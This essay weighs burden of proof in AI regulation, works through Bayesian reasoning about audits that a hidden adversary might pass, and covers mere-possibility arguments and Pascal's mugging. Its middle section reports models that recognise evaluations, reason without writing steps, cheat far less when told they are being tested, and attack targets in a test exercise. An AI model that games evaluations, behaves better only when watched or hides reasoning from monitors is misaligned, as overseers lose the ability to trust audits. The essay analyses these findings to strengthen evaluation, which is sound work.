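In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that the burden of proof should fall on developers, because tests can easily miss dangers and governments may not be able to build the expertise to find them in time. They wanted developers of the most advanced systems to have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as companies do in aviation and medical devices. A safety case is one way to do this. Another argument for this burden is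 fairness, since developers create the risk and collect the profit, while most of the people who would bear the harm never agreed to the risk.

The phrase "within acceptable limits" matters because no maker of cars, drugs or kitchen knives could prove that its product could never cause harm. Requiring a developer to prove this about its model would amount to a ban.

The opposing case starts from the harm that restrictions can do. If a government wrongly holds back a safe model, people lose whatever it would have done for them, perhaps in medicine or research, and these losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people affected. Those who want to restrict others usually have to justify it, and in this debate many of the justifications are forecasts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity are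 too unreliable to guide policy. There is no record of similar events and no accepted theory on which to base an estimate, so in their view the numbers are largely guesses. They preferred policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Developers and regulators can both appeal to the status quo. The developer is proposing a change if the status quo is a world without a certain model, but the regulator is if it is a market in which companies release models freely. Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century archbishop whose work began the modern discussion of presumption, thought every existing institution had a presumption in its favor, which "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it". He also saw that presumptions could conflict. In an example that Godden and Walton quote, a reformer who wants to abolish a restriction faces the presumption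 against change, and answers that "every Restriction is in itself an evil", so the restriction's defenders have to prove it necessary. Whately left it to common sense to decide which presumption should win, which gives a legislature little guidance.

It may be better to split the two burdens, as in the murder trial, where the defendant has to produce evidence of self-defense but the state has to persuade the jury. The argument from access to evidence is about the burden of production, and it supports placing that burden on the developer whatever one thinks of the forecasts. The developer should have to run tests, disclose the results and let less biased people check them, which would also address much of the concern about bias.

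Who should carry the burden of persuasion is a harder question, because it depends on which mistake is worse, and that varies with the restriction. A rule that developers must report serious incidents is a minor restriction, so fairly weak evidence of danger should be enough to justify it. A ban on releasing a model is much more severe, and its supporters need a stronger case, unless the harm they fear is so large or so permanent that waiting for the evidence would be worse. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasts are a strong objection to a ban that rests on a forecast alone, but a much weaker objection to a duty to test.

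### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2025 the argument turned to how much evidence governments should have before they regulate. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agreed that evidence is indispensable but warned that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They compared calls for more evidence about AI to those that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries once used to delay regulation. They argued that regulation should first help people find and study the risks, and listed 15 goals for doing so.

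Rishi Bommasani and colleagues were more comfortable with the phrase in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They wanted policy both to follow the scientific evidence and to generate more of it, for instance through greater transparency from developers and protection for outside researchers who test their models.

The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since both recommend that governments draw out evidence that developers would not otherwise provide. They differ more in which risks they emphasize in the period before that evidence arrives. Casper and colleagues have the stronger point about this period. A government that waits for proof of harm is already presuming that companies may proceed, and that presumption needs justification as much as any other. It may well be justified where the possible harm is small or reversible. But if developers hold most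 of the evidence and nobody can require them to produce it, the lack of proof is little reason to think the danger isn't real.

Recent laws mostly impose duties of production. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It does not require them to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it.

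The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. Developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act also contains a presumption of the kind Ullmann-Margalit described. If a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, regulators presume that it has high-impact capabilities, which bring it under the stricter rules. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to back up its arguments. If they are insufficient, the stricter rules apply, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

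## Reasoning about an opponent who hides evidence

A developer learns a lot when a model passes a test that 70% of flawed models fail. The developer learns much less if a flawed model can recognize the test and behave well until it ends. Security teams face the same problem with intruders who delete their traces, and intelligence agencies face it with governments that keep secrets. When an opponent can hide evidence, people should be less reassured by finding none. Some go further and treat the lack of evidence as a sign that the opponent is there, which is nearly always a mistake.

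### What clean logs are worth

Suppose a company puts the chance of an intruder at 3.3% before anyone looks at this month's logs, and assume for simplicity that the logs always look clean when nobody is inside. A clumsy thief would leave something strange in them 80% of the time, so clean logs would lower the chance of such a thief from 3.3% to about 0.7%. A careful spy might leave a trace only 5% of the time, in which case clean logs would lower the chance only to 3.1%.

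If the spy never left a trace, the estimate would stay at 3.3%. Clean logs could not raise it, however skilled the spy, because the logs were certain to be clean if nobody was inside.

These figures come from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone observes evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(E|H)P(H) / [P(E|H)P(H) + P(E|not H)P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the credence someone has in a hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E, and P(H|E) is the posterior, the credence they should have afterwards. How much the evidence should change their credence depends on the likelihood ratio, P(E|H)/P(E|not H), which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A ratio above 1 raises the credence and a ratio below 1 lowers it. For clean logs, the ratio is 0.2 with the clumsy thief and 0.95 with the careful spy.

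### An audit of a thousand models

An audit of an AI model works the same way, except that sound models sometimes fail. Suppose a developer has a prior of 10% that its model is misaligned. Misaligned models pass the audit 90% of the time, because most of them behave well while someone is checking, and sound models pass 98% of the time. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
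|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Total | 972 | 28 | 1,000 |

A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. Of the 972 models that pass, 90 are misaligned, so a pass lowers the developer's credence that a model is misaligned from 10% to about 9.3%. Of the 28 that fail, 10 are misaligned, so a failure raises it to about 36%.

If the developer weights each posterior by how likely that result is, the average comes back to the prior: 0.972 × 9.26% + 0.028 × 35.7% = 10%. This is true of any test. In symbols,

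P(H) = P(E)P(H|E) + P(not E)P(H|not E).

This is because every misaligned model either passes or fails, so the 90 that pass and the 10 that fail must add up to the original 100. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this result "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 essay. It means nobody can expect a test to make them more suspicious on average. If one result would raise the developer's credence, the other must lower it, though perhaps only slightly if that result was expected.

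If both kinds of model passed 98% of the time, the developer's credence would stay at 10% whether the model passed or failed, and the money spent on the audit would be wasted.

### Could a pass be bad news?

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that advanced models may mask unsafe behavior during evaluation, "so an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment" (roughly, scheming). The possibility of masking is a reason to give a pass less weight, but a pass can be evidence of misalignment only if misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones.

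Suppose 99% of misaligned models pass a test and 90% of sound ones do. If 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned, 909 models pass and 99 of those are misaligned, so a pass raises the credence that a model is misaligned from 10% to about 10.9%. Only one of the 91 models that fail is misaligned, so a failure lowers the credence to about 1.1%.

Few people who worry about deceptive models would be reassured if a model failed a safety test. But someone who says that failing would show the model is dangerous, and that passing would show it is dangerous and clever, is reasoning incoherently. If they expect to be more worried whatever the result, they should already be more worried before the test.

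Sound models would fail some tests more often than unsound ones. An audit might penalize honest mistakes, such as misreading an instruction, and a model working hard to look good might make fewer of them. It is harder to see why sound models would do worse on an audit for deliberate harm, which is the kind of audit that matters most here.

An auditor can also coherently worry about a result that looks too good, provided some other result would be reassuring. Suppose that 10% of misaligned models fail, 60% pass with a few mistakes and 30% pass with none. Among aligned models, 2% fail, 88% pass with a few mistakes and 10% pass with none. If the developer starts with a 10% credence that its model is misaligned, that credence should rise to 36% after a failure and to 25% after a pass with no mistakes. It should fall to 7% after a pass with a few mistakes, which happens about 85% of the time.

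Navaie's sentence is easiest to defend if it concerns deceptive models in particular. Suppose that of the 100 misaligned models, 50 don't hide their aims and pass 30% of the time, while the other 50 hide their aims and always pass. Sound models still pass 98% of the time. A pass then slightly raises the chance that the model is hiding its aims, from 5% to 5.3%, but lowers the chance that it is misaligned in any way from 10% to 6.9%, because most of the misaligned models that don't hide fail. So Navaie could be right about deception, but the developer should still be less worried after the pass than before it.

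### The quiet coast in 1942

On 14 February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Lieutenant General John DeWitt sent the US Secretary of War a memorandum that recommended removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. DeWitt, who commanded the army there, counted more than 112,000 "potential enemies" of Japanese descent. He wrote that the fact that no sabotage had taken place was "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken".

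A week later Earl Warren, then California's attorney general and a future Chief Justice of the United States, made the same argument to a House committee. He called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and said it convinced him that the sabotage to come was "timed just like Pearl Harbor was timed". Many other people thought it meant that nobody was planning any.

Ten quiet weeks made it less likely that there were saboteurs on the coast, just as a pass lowers the overall chance that a model is misaligned. Quiet was to be expected if there were no saboteurs, and although it was also likely if there were saboteurs with orders to wait, it couldn't be more likely. Careless saboteurs would probably have done something by then, so Warren could fairly have said that any saboteurs must be disciplined.

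DeWitt treated both signs of activity and their absence as evidence against the same people. In his final report on the removal, he cited supposed radio signals from the shore to enemy ships, although the Federal Communications Commission had investigated such reports and found no unlawful signals.

Better evidence was available. In January 1942 Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who had studied Japanese American communities in Los Angeles, estimated that fewer than 3% of their members might act as saboteurs or agents, and said the authorities already knew who the most dangerous ones were. His result was informative because an investigation like his could have found either a large threat or a small one.

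President Roosevelt signed the order that allowed the removal on 19 February. The government then confined about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens. A commission set up by Congress later reported in *Personal Justice Denied* (1982) that there was no documented act of sabotage or espionage by a Japanese American on the West Coast. The army had chosen these people by ancestry and taken away their homes. A precaution that harmful would have needed strong evidence, but DeWitt offered the lack of evidence as his justification.

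### Iraq's aluminum tubes

American intelligence agencies made a subtler version of this mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 they told the government that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear program. All of this was wrong. President George W. Bush asked a commission to find out how this had happened, and it published its report in 2005. *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq, begins well before the war.

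In November 1990, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had had a large one and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. They had given too much weight to the lack of evidence, given that Iraq was good at hiding its work. They correctly concluded that a lack of evidence from Iraq was not very reassuring.

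By 2002 some analysts had gone beyond that lesson. They reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have banned weapons. They also read information that contradicted their view "as evidence that Iraq was continuing to conceal its weapons programs", in the commission's words.

The clearest example is a set of high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most of the agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. They reasoned that the tubes could be used that way and that Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear program. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and analysts called this a "cover story".

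Iraq would have denied seeking centrifuges whether or not it was seeking them, so the likelihood ratio of its denial was close to 1. Analysts were right to give the denial little weight, but this was no reason to count it as evidence of centrifuges.

The tubes themselves were much better evidence. They had the same material and exact dimensions as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Someone buying parts for those rockets would almost certainly order tubes like that. Suppose, to be generous to the analysts, that someone building centrifuges would order them one time in ten, perhaps as a disguise. An analyst who was 80% sure of centrifuges before learning about the match should then have dropped to about 29%. That figure already accounts for the possibility of a disguise. Staying at 80% would amount to assuming that a centrifuge builder was as likely as a rocket builder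 to order rocket tubes.

The commission says the analysts had "erected a theory that almost could not be disproved". After the war, investigators concluded that Iraq's effort to make 81-millimeter rockets best explained the tubes.

The commission called the agencies' original hypothesis about Iraq "not unreasonable", since Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and repeatedly obstructed them. It objected that the hypothesis had hardened over time. It also found that only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy stocks of weapons. Iraq was therefore secretive even without the weapons, which made its secrecy weaker evidence of them than it seemed.

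Another error made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nearly all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission also criticized the president's daily briefings, in which a stream of reports on one topic seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source. Five independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, but five reports that repeat one source multiply them by only 3.

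### When to give up on deception

Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, addressed this problem before the Iraq estimate, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts often reject the idea that an opponent is deceiving them because they see no sign of it. Heuer argues, as DeWitt would have, that they should not expect to see signs of a well-planned deception. He therefore tells them to keep the hypothesis until they have disproved it or, at least, until "a systematic search for evidence has been made" and has found nothing.

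The analysts of 1942 and 2002 lacked the second half of this advice. It lets a search that finds nothing count as evidence against deception, so investigators can reject the hypothesis. A month-long search by outside investigators should count for more than an afternoon spent reading the logs.

Heuer also describes a way to keep analysts from treating every new fact as support for the hypothesis. They list every explanation they can think of and all the evidence, including things they would expect to see but don't. They then ask how well each item fits each explanation. Heuer compares evidence that fits many explanations to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness she has. Iraq's denial was evidence of this kind, since it fitted both centrifuges and rockets. The dimensions of the tubes were more useful because they fitted rockets much better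 than centrifuges.

He warns elsewhere in the book that people tend to see central planning behind accidents and coincidences. That is a reason to include boring explanations on the list, such as a grading error in an audit or an employee on vacation in Lisbon.

If a thorough search lowers the chance of an intruder to 2%, the company should stop attributing odd events to an intruder. It should still buy a precaution that would be worth having if the chance were only 1%.

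### Models that notice they are being tested

The audit's pass rates of 90% and 98% are invented, and developers don't know the real ones. The rate for misaligned models depends partly on how often they would notice the audit, and recent models seem to notice tests often.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many models before their developers release them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

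A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and behave no differently. Anthropic's figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 is lower partly because it uses a stricter criterion. As Cheema explains, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Anthropic counts only transcripts that score at least 6, which requires a link between the model's awareness of being tested and a concrete choice it made. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 were 36% and 32%.

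Counting only the cases where a model mentions a test would miss some cases where it is aware of one. Anthropic said the earlier Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always state that awareness.

To calculate the effect on the audit, assume the worst case, in which a misaligned model that recognizes the audit passes as often as a sound model does, 98% of the time. Suppose it passes 30% of the time when it doesn't recognize the audit. The prior is still 10%.

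| How often a misaligned model recognizes the audit | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Credence after a pass | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.31 | 3.3% | 80% |
| Half the time | 0.65 | 6.8% | 67% |
| 96% of the time | 0.97 | 9.7% | 21% |
| Always | 1 | 10% | 10% |

If the model never recognizes the audit, a pass cuts the developer's credence by two-thirds. If it recognizes the audit 96% of the time, a pass barely changes the credence. The 96% row is a pessimistic reading of the AISI result, since it assumes that whenever the model considered whether it was being tested, it recognized the test and hid successfully. Even so, the credence after a pass never rises above 10%. Awareness can make a pass uninformative, but a pass would raise the credence only if awareness helped misaligned models pass more often than sound ones.

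*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives some evidence of how much a model's behavior changes when it is told it is being tested. The experiment used Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Given a task with a tempting way to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

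Suppose an auditor sees ten clean runs in a row. If the runs are independent, a model that cheats 34% of the time would produce them about 1.6% of the time, so the auditor could be fairly sure that this wasn't such a model. But a model that cheats 34% of the time in ordinary use and 7% when it knows about the test would produce ten clean runs about 48% of the time if it knew. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it covers one line of text in one artificial task. A model may also react differently to being told about a test than to working it out. Still, an experiment like this measures how much better a model behaves when it knows about the test, which the auditor needs to know to interpret clean runs.

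Auditors can also read a model's written reasoning, but a lack of suspicious passages there is becoming weaker evidence too, because models can work out more without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's report on the AISI findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any steps, math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, write that some of the properties they track are weakening faster than they expected.

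A developer might want to discount failures as well, arguing that the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this excuse by simulating the AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 had targeted real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

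A developer can follow that advice and still give a clean audit little weight, because an audit that lowers its credence from 10% to 9.7% still lowers it. But if clean audits count for this little, the developer will end with roughly the credence it started with, so it needs a good reason for starting at 10% rather than 1% or one in a million.

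## Telling serious possibilities from arbitrary ones

A security team could name many ways its company might already be compromised. A thief might have a salesperson's password, the firewall's maker might work for a foreign government, or every processor in the building might contain a secret switch. The team plans for the thief and ignores most of the rest. Claim (a), that responsible defenders rely on the claim that an attacker is inside, therefore needs a reason why this possibility deserves a response when so many others don't. Shinder's step from "possible" to "assume" doesn't supply that reason, because it applies equally to the firewall and the processors.

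### Schneier's objections to worst-case thinking

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, argues against the habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. Assuming a breach closely resembles this habit, so anyone who defends the rule has to answer his four objections.

He first objects that worst-case thinking counts only half of the costs and benefits. This objection applies fully to "assume breach", since the phrase leaves out the cost of precautions. A team makes this mistake when it divides the network because of what an intruder could do, without considering how this would hinder the sales office. The rule for buying precautions would correct the mistake.

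Schneier also thinks that worst-case thinkers beg the question, because they expect anyone who proposes an action to prove that the worst case is impossible. The security team would be doing this if it made the sales manager prove that no thief could ever use his connection to the payroll server, but not if he only had to show that the annual chance of the loss was below 1%. Schneier puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change, which in this dispute is the security team. It ought to be able to make its case with figures.

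His third complaint is that worst-case thinking can support any policy and its opposite. A nuclear power plant could melt down, but a country that doesn't build one could run short of power and collapse into anarchy. When ash from an Icelandic volcano drifted into flight paths, planes might have crashed if they flew, but grounding them might have left patients without organs for transplants.

This complaint mostly doesn't apply to assume breach. The possibility of an intruder is a reason to cut the link between sales and payroll, not to add another. But some precautions can also help intruders. Monitoring software often has wide access to the machines it watches, so a company that installs it in case someone is inside may give an intruder a way in, as the supplier's software did in the Solorigate attack.

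Finally, Schneier says that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance" by shifting attention from what people know to what they can imagine. A team deserves this criticism if it treats its clean logs as evidence of a cunning intruder, but not if it cites Mandiant's records of intruders who stayed in other networks for months, because it is then using what people know.

A careful team still resembles Schneier's description, but it assumes a breach when it looks for weak points, not when it sets its budget. Rich (2009), in *Possibility is not Probability*, a post for the security research firm Securosis, is a little stricter. When people plan scenarios, he lets them assume that anything that can happen will happen, but not when they design their actual security, and he thinks the mere possibility of an attack is rarely a good reason to spend money. For example, he thought an average Mac in 2009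 was more likely to break because of antivirus software than to catch a virus. A commenter, Russell Thomas, added that when controls against improbable threats are harsh, staff are highly likely to find ways around them.

### The pistol in the factory

Schneier's objections leave open which possibilities a team should take seriously. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, worked on that question for nanotechnology. Critics feared that it would produce insect-sized weapons, enthusiasts hoped that it would cure major diseases, and nobody could put a meaningful probability on either. Both sides relied on what Hansson calls mere possibility arguments, which draw a practical conclusion from the bare claim that an action may have certain consequences. The negative version runs:

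1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore, A should not happen.

In the positive version, B is something good and the conclusion is that people should do A.

Such arguments are sometimes sound. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone says, "Don't, it might be loaded." Hansson thinks the visitor should heed the warning, even though there is no reason to believe the pistol is loaded.

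Two features of the case seem to explain why. The visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down, and people do load pistols. In *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, the philosopher John Norton (2022) counts a thing as possible in the empirical sense when evidence gives it some positive support, and it isn't enough that nobody can rule it out. What people know about pistols gives that support to the idea that one might be loaded, but nothing supports the idea that the factory's stapler is.

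Because support comes in degrees, people can also set a minimum below which they stop calling something possible. Norton suggests 0.001 as an example. Getting no heads in ten fair coin tosses has a chance of 1/1,024, so it wouldn't count as possible. Norton admits that the threshold is arbitrary.

People need some such limit because they can invent mere possibility arguments endlessly. Almost anything a person does or fails to do could start a quarrel that grows into a war. Hansson warns that people may therefore consider only the possibilities somebody happened to mention, or pick the ones that suit a view they already hold. In a later paper, *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson adds that the selection is most likely to be biased when one side has more money or passion. For example, security companies employ people to describe the attacks their products stop, but hardly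 anyone is employed to describe what those products might break.

### Hansson's tests and his five steps

The best response to a mere possibility argument is often to find the probability. In Hansson's example, someone who hears that cigarettes can kill replies that newspapers report the same about eggs and milk. One can answer that about half of smokers die prematurely because of smoking. Hansson proposes two tests for cases where no such figure is available.

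The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and important as the original one. For example, insect-sized flying robots could carry out attacks, but they could also gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. If the good effect is as plausible and important as the bad one, the argument against the robots fails, but this gives no reason to favor them either. If the good effect is more important, the argument favors the robots.

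The test of alternative causes is to check whether the harm would be just as plausible without the action. Some critics feared a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology. Hansson replies that almost any useful new technology could create such a gap, including whatever a government funded instead, so the fear is no reason to single out nanotechnology. He applies the same test to hopes. Nanotechnology might make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology, and until somebody has a credible design, the hope is a reason to support research in general.

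In 2011 he built the tests into a procedure with five steps:

1. Search for possibilities that point in different directions, including ones nobody has raised.
2. Use science to make them more specific or to refute them.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are by whether they involve something new, whether their effects have limits in space and time, and whether they interfere with complex systems.
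5. Imagine looking back from each of the ways things might turn out, and choose a course that would be defensible in all of them, given what people knew when they chose.

The second step can eliminate a possibility without disproving it. Science can't show with absolute certainty that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine never contributes to autism in any child. But Hansson points out that studies have found autism to be no more common among vaccinated children, and that nobody has described a plausible way for the vaccine to cause it. The vaccine might cause autism only in the sense that ice cream with strawberries might cause it, or that the vaccine might protect against it.

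The marks in the fourth step come from earlier work on dangers that nobody has identified. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, imagines a plan to replace the common earthworm with a genetically altered species that aerates soil better. Even if scientists had answered every specific worry, it would be reasonable to reject the plan, because the worm is new, would spread everywhere and would disturb ecosystems, perhaps irreversibly. By contrast, a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to a nuclear war by some unforeseeable route, but so might a decision not to build it. Hansson considers an asymmetry between acting and not acting necessary, though not sufficient, for taking unknown dangers seriously.

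Excessive caution can also prevent people from learning that a danger is imaginary. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning that a substance called polywater might convert all the water on Earth and end life. Researchers soon showed that polywater didn't exist. Hansson observes that if everyone had heeded the warning and stopped experimenting, people might still not know that.

### A password, a processor and a model

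Suppose one administrator's password opens every system in the company. A thief with that password could take everything. An administrator with full access could also rescue the company when a server fails, but the company can keep most of that benefit by locking an emergency password in a safe. The harm also depends on the arrangement, because a thief with one password would get less if the company split the permissions among several accounts. So the possibility passes both tests. It is also more than a mere possibility, since investigators have plenty of records of thieves using real accounts.

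Most of the assume-breach approach depends on possibilities like this one. They support planning for an attacker who *may* be inside, or may get in this year, and that is a weaker claim than (a). They don't establish what the attacker can do, so the threat model has to specify it.

Now suppose someone suggests that every processor in the world contains a secret backdoor, so the company shouldn't keep its payroll on computers. The harm would be great, but the backdoor is equally plausible whichever computers the company buys, so it gives the company no reason to prefer one supplier to another. Dividing the network wouldn't remove the backdoor either. The only real alternative is to run the payroll on paper, where lost files, forged checks and unpaid staff are much more plausible than the backdoor.

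This verdict could change if researchers found a backdoor in one maker's processors, because the company would then have a reason to buy from another. A government that could afford to make its own processors has an option the company lacks. A precaution against ordinary thieves may also help against a backdoor at no extra cost. If the payroll server can't send data outside the company, a backdoor that relies on doing so is less useful to whoever planted it.

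The third possibility is that a company lets an AI model write and install all its software, and the model turns out to be misaligned. The model could also prevent disasters, since people using AI tools have found many of the flaws in this year's register. That is a strong argument against banning the model, but the company would still keep most of the benefit if it limited what the model can change and checked its work.

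The test of alternative causes is harder to pass, since human programmers can sabotage software too. But a thousand companies using the same misaligned model could all have the same problem at once, while a few dishonest programmers at each company would cause different problems at different times. Anthropic's incidents also provide specific evidence, though they support the possibility of a reckless model better than that of a scheming one.

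| | Is it new? | Could the harm spread without limit? | Does it involve a complex system that is hard to restore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen administrator password | No | Usually not | The company's network, which backups may restore |
| Backdoor in every processor | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned model in charge of the code | Yes | Yes, if many companies use the same model | Yes |

The stolen password is the most probable of the three possibilities, but it scores lowest on Hansson's marks of seriousness because he designed them for dangers nobody can yet describe, and people have described stolen passwords thoroughly. The processor scores well on the marks but fails the tests, so a team that looked only for frightening features would rank the three badly. The model passes the tests and has most of the marks, which is a good reason for a company to prepare for that possibility even though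 it hasn't seen it happen.

### Pascal's mugging

If a possible harm is large enough, it can seem wrong to dismiss it, whatever the reason. The rule for buying precautions has the same weakness, because the probability needed to justify a precaution approaches zero as the loss grows. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) named this problem after the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

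In Yudkowsky's example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it, and the stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

The threat is absurd, but it is hard to assign it a probability low enough to justify ignoring it. One common method gives a hypothesis less credence the longer its shortest description is. This lowers the probability that the stranger has magic powers, but the stranger can write down a huge number of victims in a few symbols. The number of victims therefore grows much faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected loss is still enormous.

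In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells a version with a promise instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal extra days of happy life for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected gain is 100 days, compared with the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

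A security vendor could try the same trick. Suppose a company puts the chance of a far-fetched attack at one in a trillion, and the vendor charges $100,000 to halve the damage. The purchase would be worthwhile if the attack would otherwise cost more than $200 quadrillion. If the company lowered its estimate to one in a quadrillion, the vendor could imagine a loss a thousand times larger.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misuse the term for any case with high stakes, when it also requires a very small probability. A developer that has reasons for a 10% credence that its model is misaligned isn't facing a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his career warning about AI, thinks that people worried about human extinction should not argue from tiny probabilities. Someone who would act however small the probability was has no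 need to gather more evidence.

### What the replies cost

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) applies tests similar to Hansson's. The mugger tricks Pascal by drawing attention only to his own story. For all Pascal knows, another being in the alley will reward him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet. That is no less likely than the mugger's story, so the two possibilities cancel.

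On this view, Pascal should not ignore a possibility just because it is improbable. A short drive has a tiny chance of making climate change worse and an even smaller chance of making it better. Hiller and Hasan think the driver should take that difference into account.

Yudkowsky had already seen that this reply requires the probabilities to cancel exactly, because even the smallest difference between them, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would outweigh everything else. One of his readers argued that the probabilities do differ, since people keep their word slightly more often than chance. Hiller and Hasan answer that a being with such powers would have little need for a wallet, so the request is evidence against the mugger's story. They also say that Pascal has no reason to give either set of strange possibilities a higher total value. This is convincing in the mugger's case, but it is a large step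 from Pascal's ignorance to the conclusion that two enormous quantities are exactly equal.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested treating a hypothesis as less probable the more people it places at one person's mercy. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this "leverage penalty" might penalize hypotheses that are probable enough to deserve attention. For example, an astronomer who finds an asteroid heading for Earth may be able to save billions of people. A large enough penalty would make her doubt her telescope because so many lives depend on what it shows.

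A simpler rule is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who recommended it in a 1714 letter. But suppose a company ignores anything less likely than one in a million, and attackers have ten million separate ways to attack it, each with a one in 100 million chance of happening. The company would ignore them all, although the chance that at least one will happen is nearly 10%. It could group the attacks together, but then it needs a rule for grouping. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that one way of handling such cases brings back the extreme verdicts that discounting was supposed to prevent.

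Another reply is to put an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. This works well for a company's own money. If it has $50 million to lose, the threshold for the $100,000 precaution that halves the loss can't fall below 0.4%, however large a loss the vendor describes. The limit works less well for harm to other people. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that if the value of the world has a ceiling, the importance of helping people here could depend on how much good has happened in distant galaxies. If enough good had happened there, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might hardly matter.

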